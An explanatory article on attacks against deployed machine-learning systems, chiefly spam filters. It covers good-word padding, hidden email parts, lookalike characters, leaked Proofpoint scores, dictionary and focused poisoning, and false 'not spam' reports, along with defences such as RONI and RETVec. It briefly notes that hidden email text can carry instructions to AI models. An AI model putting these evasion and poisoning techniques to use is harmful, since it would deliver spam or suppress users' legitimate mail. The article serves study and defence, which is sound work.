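# Attacks on deployed machine-learning systems: spam filters, search ranking and voice assistants

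## How deployed learning systems are attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Such systems filter spam from email, rank web pages for search engines, and turn speech into commands for voice assistants. They all accept input from strangers, some of whom profit when the system makes a mistake. A spammer earns money when an advertisement gets through, and a shop gains customers when its page rises in the search results.

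Attackers can manipulate a deployed learning system without stealing a password or breaking into a server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) identifies prompts, retrieved content, sensor inputs, training data, memory and connected tools as channels through which an outsider can alter a system's behaviour while its infrastructure stays intact. The paper also warns against counting every mistake as an attack. It considers an attack successful only if an adversary had a feasible path, the analyst has stated what that adversary could do, and the resulting behaviour defeats the system's purpose. A spam filter that misfiles a newsletter without any adversary's involvement has made an error but has not been attacked.

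### One email through a spam filter

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or not spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes one such filter, SpamBayes, in enough detail to trace how it processes a message.

The mail server first collects the message, including its text, attachments and technical data about the sender. Preprocessing then splits the text into tokens, which are mostly single words. For each token, SpamBayes stores an estimate of the probability that an email containing it is spam, calculated from the token's past occurrences in spam and in legitimate mail. SpamBayes treats the tokens as independent evidence and combines their estimates into one score for the message using Fisher's method, a standard way of combining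 significance tests. It then compares the score with two thresholds and labels the message spam, unsure or "ham" (legitimate mail). The mail program acts on the label, for instance by moving the message to the spam folder, and the user can move it back. From time to time the filter retrains by recalculating its estimates from newer mail, so the messages of one month affect what gets through in the next.

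Besides the words in a message, Gmail's spam filters use characteristics of the sender's IP address (the numerical address of a machine on the internet), domain names, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and input from users, according to Google's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*. Google relies on user input to keep up with changing spam tactics, but anyone can open an account and supply it.

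An outsider has some influence at every step of the loop:

| Step | What the system does | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Accepts a message from anyone | Choose the wording, the attachments and the sending address |
| Preprocessing | Splits text into tokens and unpacks attachments | Make the software's version differ from the reader's, for example by putting the text into a picture |
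| Score | Turns tokens and other signals into a number | Add or remove the signals that carry most weight |
| Threshold | Compares the number with a cut-off | Mail trial messages to an account of their own and note which ones pass |
| Action | Delivers, files or blocks the message | Profit from the consequence, such as a rival's lost mail |
| User feedback | Records reports and corrections | File false reports |
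| Retraining | Updates the model on recent mail | Send messages whose purpose is to enter the training data |

Search engines and voice assistants follow much the same loop. A search engine collects pages and the links between them, then uses its scores to rank the pages. A voice assistant collects sound through a microphone and may respond by making a purchase or unlocking a door. Large products also put other components between these steps. In Gmail, for example, one component routes attachments to malware scanners, and researchers have attacked that component on its own.

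### Errors and threat models

A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier lets through, such as a fake bank notice in the inbox. A false positive is a harmless input that it flags, such as a supplier's invoice in the spam folder. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so a stricter filter stops more fake notices but also flags more invoices.

Spammers usually want false negatives, but attackers can also benefit from false positives. Huang and colleagues imagine a spammer who makes a filter block so much legitimate mail that its user switches it off, and a business owner who wants a competitor's filter to block customers' orders. Users may not notice the lost mail for a while. *The War Against Spam*, an overview of Google's email defences, reports that users rarely feel the need to check their spam folders and treats this as evidence of precise filtering,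 but the same habit would hide a successful attack.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. One for email might describe a spammer who wants an advertisement delivered, knows that the filter counts words but not which words it weights most heavily, and can change only the text of their own messages. Claims that a filter is secure or insecure mean little without a threat model.

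### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, without changing the model itself. Spammers do this when they misspell words that would identify a message as an advertisement. Poisoning means changing the data or feedback a model learns from, so that it later produces wrong outputs. For example, a spammer could send junk mail full of ordinary business vocabulary, so that a filter that trains on it starts to block business mail.

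The spammer attacks on working filters that Huang and colleagues knew of were mostly evasion, but poisoning also happens outside the laboratory. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) lists poisoning among the main types of attack on classifiers and reports that its most common form is "model skewing", an attempt to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects.

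An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong but the input still serves the attacker's purpose. One example is an advertisement that a program has reworded until it passes a spam filter and readers still understand the offer.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters. A spammer might, for example, have obtained a copy of a company's filter, including the number stored for each token. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and may only be able to send inputs and see outputs, like a spammer who mails test messages to a private account and checks which folder they land in. Many real situations fall between the two. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025)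 consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. White-box tests are still useful because they show how a system fares against the best-informed opponent.

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, points out that even a black-box attacker knows at least the task and must have some idea of which features matter. Its example is a malware detector that runs a program and monitors its behaviour. Adding code that never executes has no effect on such a detector.

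An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can train or obtain a substitute model to stand in for it. A spammer, for example, might collect a few thousand spam and legitimate emails, train a private filter on them, reword an advertisement until it passes that filter, and then send it to Gmail users. An attack built on a substitute and then used on the target is called a transfer attack. It can work because models that learn the same task often draw overlapping boundaries between the classes. Vassilev and colleagues report that success also depends on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

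An attacker can also query the target directly. If it returns a confidence score, the attacker can make small changes to the input and see which way the score moves. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still map the boundary between the two labels through repeated queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Probing on that scale leaves traces, and Biggio and Roli list detecting it among the available defences.

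### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let *x* be an input in the form of a list of numbers. For an email, each number might count how often one word occurs. Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the model assigns to it. The attacker looks for a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε* and *x* + *d* lies in Φ(*x*).

‖*d*‖ is the size of the change, *ε* is the largest change the attacker can make, and Φ(*x*) is the set of altered inputs that still do their job. In an image, a small change may be a shift in brightness too faint to see. In an email, function matters most, since a person must still be able to read the offer and follow the link. Text can also change only in whole steps, such as adding a word. Malware is even more constrained because the altered program must still run and do its damage. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups applied image-style methods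 to network security and found that the methods produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

The gradient of a model's score lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly. An attacker can use it to find which features to alter, and in which direction, for the greatest effect. In a linear filter, which multiplies each word count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the list of weights. Suppose "prize" has weight 2, "winner" 1.5 and "agenda" −1, and the filter blocks anything that scores above 2. A message with "prize" and "winner" scores 3.5. Disguising "prize" lowers the score to 1.5, whereas adding "agenda" once lowers it only to 2.5. In a neural network the gradient depends on the input, so the attacker makes a small change, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the label changes or the input has been altered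 as much as allowed.

Attackers can evade nonlinear classifiers with gradient descent, although an early attack was too weak to show this. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples when the classifier was nonlinear. They suspected that the classifier's complex transformation of the input protected it. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers then used gradient descent to evade nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

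Biggio and Roli argue that a spammer gains by pushing a message as far into the legitimate class as readers will tolerate, which also makes a transfer attack more likely to work. Research on images often looks instead for the smallest change that flips the label, which is a good way to study how sensitive a model is. To account for stronger attacks, Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier against attacks of increasing strength and plotting its accuracy at each level. Of two filters, the one that is more accurate on ordinary mail may be the first to fail as attacks get stronger.

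### Three grades of evidence

Published attacks differ in how close they came to doing harm, and some have been used in the real world. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues cite this figure, which does not show how many attempts succeeded.

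Researchers have carried out other attacks on live products as demonstrations. In one case, they trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration that led to no attacks in the wild.

The remaining grade of evidence is laboratory tests on models. Huang and colleagues, for example, poisoned SpamBayes using training mail they had assembled themselves, and they set the attacker's share of it. Such a test can show that a model fails under stated conditions, but not that an outsider could create those conditions or that the attack would get past the sender checks and other protections around a commercial filter. A demonstration on a live product removes much of that doubt, but it doesn't show whether anyone would find the attack worth the effort.

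MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, grades attacks in a similar way in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques against AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack to test defences) or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The "demonstrated" grade is slightly broader than a demonstration on a live product, because a realistic system need not have customers. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users of the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by grade.

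A lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that nobody uses a technique. When an attack evades a filter, that filter raises no alarm, which is one reason the frequency of real attacks is hard to measure.

### Where the field began

Researchers published poisoning attacks on worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Also in 2006, "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" by Barreno and colleagues divided the possible attacks into those on training and those on the finished model. Many papers nevertheless date adversarial machine learning to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Szegedy's group was trying to understand what such networks learn, and found a weakness that people who worked on spam and malware already knew from simpler models.

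The first work on evading a kind of filter in actual use came from Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. They showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear classifier while leaving it fully readable. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back further, to a 1988 theoretical paper by Kearns and Li, but that paper dealt with malicious errors in training data, which is closer to poisoning.

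## Getting spam past a filter by rewriting the message

Spammers choose the words that a filter scores. To study how much this helps spammers, researchers started with filters simple enough to analyze by hand.

### How a word-based filter scores a message

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, called naive Bayes the de facto standard for spam filtering. Such a filter, like SpamBayes, learns from past mail how strongly each word points to spam. It starts from the overall proportion of spam and adjusts it for every word in the message:

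log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which depends only on the fraction of incoming mail that is spam. The sum adds one number for each word. P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam email contains the word, so a word more common in spam adds a positive number and one more common in legitimate mail adds a negative number. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

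The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class. The word "meeting" therefore counts equally in a message's favour whether the rest of the text is about a budget or pills.

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of incoming mail is spam, which makes the prior odds 1.5 to 1, and that the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed 9 to 1. In natural logarithms, the prior is 0.41 and the threshold is 2.20. For simplicity, the filter considers only words that appear in the message.

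| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.2% | +3.91 |
| discount | 12% | 3% | +1.39 |
| order | 10% | 5% | +0.69 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |
| attached | 2% | 12% | −1.79 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |

An advertisement with the first three words scores 6.40, or odds of 600 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. The spammer leaves the offer unchanged and adds "meeting" and "attached" at the bottom, which lowers the score to 2.53, still slightly above the threshold. Adding "Thursday" lowers it to 0.92, and the message goes through. The odds are now 2.5 to 1, so by the filter's estimate the message is still more likely to be spam than not. It passes because the threshold is set high to protect legitimate mail.

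### Filtering as a game

Dalvi's group treated filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In their experiments the spammer gained 20 units for every spam message that got through and lost one unit for every word added, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile. The filter lost one unit for each spam message it missed and 10, 100 or 1,000 units for each legitimate message it blocked.

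The spammer's best move is the smallest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold. If every word counts equally toward the size of the change, the spammer adds the words with the most negative weights first. If words count differently, for example because long words count more than short ones, the spammer faces a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose items that reach a target with the smallest total size. The researchers solved it approximately by computer.

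One test set, Ling-Spam, contained 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. Because the legitimate mail came from a single specialist list, words that strongly indicate legitimate mail were probably easier to find than they would be in a general mailbox.

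Dalvi and colleagues then modified the filter to anticipate the spammer's changes. When a message looks legitimate, the modified filter identifies which spam messages the spammer could have turned into it, and raises its estimate of the probability of spam accordingly. This is possible because a spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message passes, so removing any one of the added words puts the score back above the threshold. The modified filter missed 93 spam messages instead of 481 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer substituted synonyms instead of adding words, it missed 164.

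These results depend on the generous assumptions that the spammer knows every probability in the filter but is unaware of the countermove, and that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs. A spammer who suspected the countermove could defeat the filter's search by adding enough extra words that no single deletion would bring the score back over the threshold.

The researchers also let the spammer and the filter take turns repeatedly, and in the version where the spammer added words, they never reached an equilibrium. Words the spammer had just used became evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them. They then became evidence of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them.

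### Guessing good words and probing for them

Spammers do not normally know the filter's probabilities. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured how well an outsider could get spam past a filter without that knowledge.

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. They set both to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. To compare attacks, they estimated how many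 added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words will make a message look legitimate, without testing them on the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers were already padding their messages with them, so the average dictionary word had become a slight sign of spam. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam worked much better. With the best source of ordinary English for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. However, the list from Reuters news articles that worked best against naive Bayes required 735 words against maximum entropy, and a spammer who is only guessing cannot tell which list to use.

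In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with one message that gets through and one that does not, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. This produces two nearly identical messages on either side of the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds candidate words to the blocked one, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A slower version also ranks the good words by strength, testing them in combination with words that count towards spam.

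| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with the best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Probing for any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Probing for the strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat by probing, because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding its strongest good word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek trained another maximum entropy filter with smaller weights. The spammer had to add 60% to 100% more words to beat it, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

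Probing a filter with test messages is more worthwhile when the filter protects more accounts. Lowd and Meek estimate that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million spam emails delivered, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can find ordinary paragraphs on the web that contain the same words. It could also misclassify messages at random to confuse a spammer who is probing it, but the spammer can repeat each test and average the results, and users would suffer the extra errors.

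Only frequent retraining worked as a defense. Before retraining, padding spam with the strongest words made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. Lowd and Meek then added padded spam to the training data and gave it extra weight, and both filters went back to blocking about as much as before the attack. They did not test a spammer who probes the retrained filter for new words, but wrote that they assumed and hoped filters could retrain faster than spammers could find them. Retraining also gives spammers another way to attack the filter, since they can file false "not spam" reports.

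### Padding that the recipient never sees

A hundred stray words make an advertisement look odd, so a spammer would prefer to hide them from the recipient. Bursztein describes a spammer who did this in Gmail. An email can have several parts, and the spammer noticed that if the same part appeared more than once, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He added a hidden first part containing many reputable domain names to make the message look legitimate to the classifier, while the recipient saw only the advertisement.

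This was a good-word attack that used domain names instead of words, but it also exploited a difference between the text Gmail displayed and the text it classified. Adjusting the weight of each domain name would not have removed that difference. Filters need to discard text that the mail program won't show, or treat it as suspicious. People other than spammers can also use hidden text to give instructions to AI models that read email.

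Bursztein presents this as a real attack rather than a laboratory test. He wrote in 2018 that it happened "a few years back" and did not say how many messages got through.

### How leaked scores let outsiders copy a filter

Lowd and Meek's spammer learns only whether each test message passed. Pearce and Landers (2019) showed that Proofpoint's email filter also revealed numerical scores, which are far more useful to an attacker. Their *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* provides code for collecting the scores and building a copy of the scoring model.

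Proofpoint Email Protection wrote its scores into the header, the block of technical data that accompanies every email. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers sent many emails through the system and collected these scores. They then used correlations to find which of the several kinds of score best reflected the system's overall judgement. This was "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages.

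They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring word order. They could test this substitute model as often as they liked without sending Proofpoint another email. With it, they found that words such as "calculation" and "asset" raised the score, while "software" and "unsub" lowered it. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real system.

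An attacker who was not a Proofpoint customer could still collect scores by sending mail to invented addresses. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if a customer's system accepted such mail, a later mail server could return it to the sender with the scores still in the header.

The company did not announce a patch. It recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, which stops mail to invalid addresses before it can bounce, and said they could also stop adding the score header. Each customer has to change these settings. The company's advisory lists all versions of Email Protection as affected, and its severity rating includes the standard codes for a working exploit and a temporary fix.

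Proofpoint disputed that the attack mattered much in practice and rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an intermediate result that did not directly decide whether to block a message. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that the vast majority of customers used a second scoring engine, which adapted to each recipient in real time. These are the vendor's own claims, but they point to missing evidence that better scores got more emails delivered. MITRE ATLAS concludes from the improved scores that the researchers had bypassed the system, but it doesn't give the number of emails tested or delivered. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the official US entry for the vulnerability, is more cautious and describes delivery of malicious email only as the attacker's goal.

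### Limiting what a filter reveals

In *The War Against Spam*, Google's engineers had already considered the risk of publishing scores. Gmail could help honest users by sorting the spam folder by score, which would make misfiled mail easier to find, and by putting the score in the header for people who read their mail in another program. The engineers give both as examples of helpful features that can make a filter easier to reverse-engineer, since spammers regularly test whether their messages arrive.

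Bursztein advises services to give as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and to avoid returning confidence values or detailed error codes. He also recommends limiting how many tests one account or IP address can run, though he notes that such limits have created a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses. Requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, did not solve the problem either. According to Google's engineers, spammers got people to solve the puzzles, sometimes for pay and sometimes without their knowledge.

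Lowd and Meek's attacks used only the filter's verdict on each message, which an account holder can see even if the service hides its scores. Secrecy and rate limits therefore make probing slower and harder but don't prevent it.

A filter is also harder to evade when it uses evidence besides the words. Gmail combines a reputation system for senders, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other methods, so a spammer's message has to get past all of them. Gmail immediately labels mail from senders with a very bad reputation as spam, however harmless the wording. Spammers have responded by sending from reputable free email services.

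### Misspellings and lookalike characters

A spammer can also disguise the bad words instead of adding good ones. If a filter has never seen the spelling "p1lls", the word adds nothing to the score. In the invented example, disguising "pills" and "discount" lowers the log-odds by 5.30 to 1.10, well below the threshold. Retraining lets the filter recognize the new spelling, but the spammer can choose from many others.

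Google (2023) reports that attackers also use homoglyphs and invisible characters. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". With either method, a person sees the same word while the software receives a different string.

Google responded with RETVec, a text encoder built into Gmail's spam classifier. An encoder turns text into numbers that a neural network can process. Many encoders look up words or fragments in a fixed vocabulary, which works badly for deliberate misspellings. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no vocabulary. The method takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's standard numerical code as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 numbers per word. A small neural network then compresses these to 256.

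The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, most with artificial typing errors. Each batch contained two versions of the same word, and the training rewarded the network for placing these close together and different words further apart. As a result, a misspelled word usually ends up near the original, and the classifier can treat the two similarly.

Google reported that the change improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of specialised processors by 83%. According to the research paper, the 38% is the share of spam missed by the old model that the new one caught. With both models set to block 0.80% of legitimate mail, the share of all spam caught rose by only about half a percentage point. These figures imply that the old model missed roughly 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. This is a large improvement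 for a service that handles as much mail as Gmail, but the test used Google's internal evaluation data and measured spam in general, so it does not show how well the new model resists someone actively trying to beat it.

The paper also reports a test against such attacks, on news articles, not email. The researchers ran three programs that alter characters until a classifier changes its answer. These succeeded against 71.3% of articles when the classifier used SentencePiece, a common vocabulary-based encoder, and against 44.8% when it used RETVec. RETVec did almost as well without its small neural network, at 45.6%, so most of the protection in this test came from the way it represents characters. RETVec is far from solving the problem, since the attacks still worked nearly half the time. An encoder that corrects for spelling also offers no obvious protection against good words, because spammers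 can spell them correctly.

### Tests on neural filters in 2025

The filters in Lowd and Meek's experiments added up word weights. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six neural networks on public collections of email and tested them. Such networks can also take account of word order and context. They used one of the six, an LSTM (a network that processes words in sequence), to find the words most strongly associated with spam, then altered those words in several ways. Because they chose the words using the LSTM, the attack on the other five filters was a transfer attack.

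For three of the filters, the table shows the percentage of messages from the Enron collection that each classified correctly. "Dense" is a plain feed-forward network, and the convolutional network detects short patterns in the text.

| Alteration to the selected words | LSTM | Dense | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" marker | 55.4 | 81.1 | 88.8 |
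| Deleted | 65.4 | 79.6 | 77.6 |
| Extra characters inserted | 64.4 | 79.4 | 77.1 |
| Letters swapped | 85.1 | 89.8 | 88.4 |
| Replaced with synonyms | 96.3 | 96.8 | 97.1 |

The attack did the most damage to the LSTM used to select the words, but it also worked against the other filters. The Enron collection contains similar numbers of spam and legitimate messages, so 55% accuracy is only slightly better than giving every message the same label.

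A spammer would find some of these alterations hard to use. Deleting the words that sell the product may ruin the advertisement, and inserting characters makes it harder to read. In the paper's example, "localhost" becomes "loscahblhost". Replacing words with synonyms keeps the message readable but had little effect, partly because many of the selected words had no synonyms.

It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy was spam getting through. Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute most of the new errors to spam that passed for legitimate mail, but their tables count these errors as false positives, which the paper defines elsewhere as legitimate mail classified as spam. The percentages are therefore better evidence that altered words confuse neural filters than of how often a spammer would succeed. They also do not apply directly to a service such as Gmail, which does not rely on the words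 alone.

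## Corrupting a spam filter through training data and user reports

A spam filter has to be retrained to keep up with new spam, so strangers write part of its training data. Anyone who can email the filter's users can add text to that data, and on a webmail service anyone who opens an account can also add labels.

### How a correctly labelled email can do harm

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes through its training data in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim always labelled the email as spam. An organisation that retrains every week on all its incoming mail would train on such messages automatically. Labelling by hand would not keep them out, because they are spam. Barreno adds in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008)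 that hardly any user could tell which spam messages would damage the filter.

The damage comes from the ordinary words in the message. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

SpamBayes moves a word's score towards 0.5 if few training messages contain that word. Only the most informative words, up to 150, count towards a message's overall score. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores below 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

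In an invented example, a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "surveyor" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and no spam. The word's spam score is 0.02. If an attacker sends 101 emails containing the word and the filter learns them as spam, the score rises to 0.83. The score of a common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. Rare words are therefore the easiest to corrupt, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the victim's next email. Nelson (2010) points out this trade-off in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. An attacker can get around it by including a great many words.

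### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that each contain a whole dictionary, so that a filter trained on them as spam will block legitimate mail of every kind and users will stop using it.

Nelson and colleagues took their mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages, built from the Enron company's email with spam added. Their main training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker's share ranged from 0.1% to 10%. Nelson gives the results for 101 attack emails, or about 1%:

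| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common words on Usenet | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common words on Usenet | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

Nobody could send an email with every possible token, so the first row is an upper limit. Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, was a better source than the dictionary because its users wrote slang and common misspellings, as people do in email.

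The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, those with 90,000 Usenet words each contained 6.4 times as many tokens in total as all the original mail combined. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, so a simple size limit would have kept these attack emails out of training. An attacker could spread the dictionary over shorter messages, but would have to send more of them. The experiments also did not test whether users would give up on the filter.

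### Blocking one expected message

A focused attack tries to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends the victim spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. These emails can be a normal length.

In the 2008 experiments, the training set had 5,000 messages and the attacker sent 300 emails. (The paper gives this as 16% of the training mail, but it is 6%.) When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets. Nelson later repeated the test with 10,000 training messages and used only targets longer than 100 tokens. When the attacker knew half the tokens, 101 attack emails made the filter classify more than 90% of the targets as spam or "unsure".

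Automatically generated messages are easier to guess because they follow a template. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz exploited this to attack emails from the online voting system Helios, which give voters the password they need to vote. They mixed words from Helios's templates with typical spam vocabulary and trained Bogofilter, a filter similar to SpamBayes, on the resulting emails. In some cases, fewer than 50 attack emails of 115 words each pushed a genuine election email over Bogofilter's 99% spam threshold.

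That experiment assumed that the voter marks every attack email as spam. Bogofilter can also be set to learn from its own verdicts, in which case the attack would not need the voter's help. A voter who never receives the invitation may not notice, and Helios does not follow up with people who fail to vote. Jonker and colleagues suggest that voters add the election address to a list of trusted senders and that officials announce the emails by text message. They did not try the attack on Gmail because they feared it might teach Gmail's shared filter to block real election mail.

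### Two defences and what they cost

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new email, RONI trains one small filter with the email and another without it, then compares them on messages with known labels. If including the email causes too many extra errors, RONI discards it. In a first test, RONI caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

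Nelson then tested RONI on training sets of about 1,000 messages, of which the attacker controlled 1%, or about ten. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter still recognised as legitimate under the dictionary attacks, and how many of the target messages it recognised under the focused attacks.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
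| Usenet dictionary | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of tokens known | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of tokens known | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all tokens known | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed every dictionary-attack email but only 25% of the focused-attack emails, even when the attacker knew the whole target message. A focused attack does little harm to other mail, so its effect rarely shows up on the test messages.

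Without any attack, RONI discarded 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of spam from the training data. The filter then recognised slightly less legitimate mail, but it caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, perhaps because some of the discarded messages had been making it less accurate. RONI also takes a lot of computation because it has to train several filters for every email it checks. And it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they differ from earlier spam, so the filter learns to catch that kind more slowly through retraining.

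The other defence resets the thresholds after each retraining, using the scores of mail held back from training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new thresholds might still separate them. With this defence, the filter sent no legitimate mail to the spam folder. However, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", which left the user to sort it.

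These were laboratory attacks, but Nelson reproduces four emails from 2006 to 2010 that look like real attempts. They consist of strings of unrelated words and advertise nothing. Nelson did not see enough of them to poison a large commercial filter.

### False "not spam" reports

An attacker who can get messages labelled as legitimate, not just as spam, can also make the filter let spam through. Nelson simulated this by combining the headers of a spammer's mail with harmless text. When such messages, labelled as legitimate, made up 1% of the training set, more than 80% of the spammer's later mail was not identified as spam, compared with about 10% before the attack.

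An attacker has to trick the user of a personal filter into mislabelling email, but on webmail the attacker can open an account, send spam to it and report the spam as legitimate. Yahoo researchers described this risk in 2009. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues examined four months of user votes at a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from accounts they had taken over, so that their sending addresses could stay in use for longer. The researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have compromised.

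Google has seen the same tactic in Gmail. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly flag huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is good evidence that real spammers try to poison a major filter, but not that they succeed. Bursztein calls the campaigns attempts and does not disclose how much they changed the filter, whether more spam reached inboxes, or how Google noticed them. The spammers' persistence might mean that the tactic works, but false reports take so little effort that they are worth trying even if they rarely work.

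### False complaints and one-star ratings

People also use false reports to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein calls this one of the worst cases Google saw that year, and describes a black-market post about how to "use Google" to eliminate a competitor.

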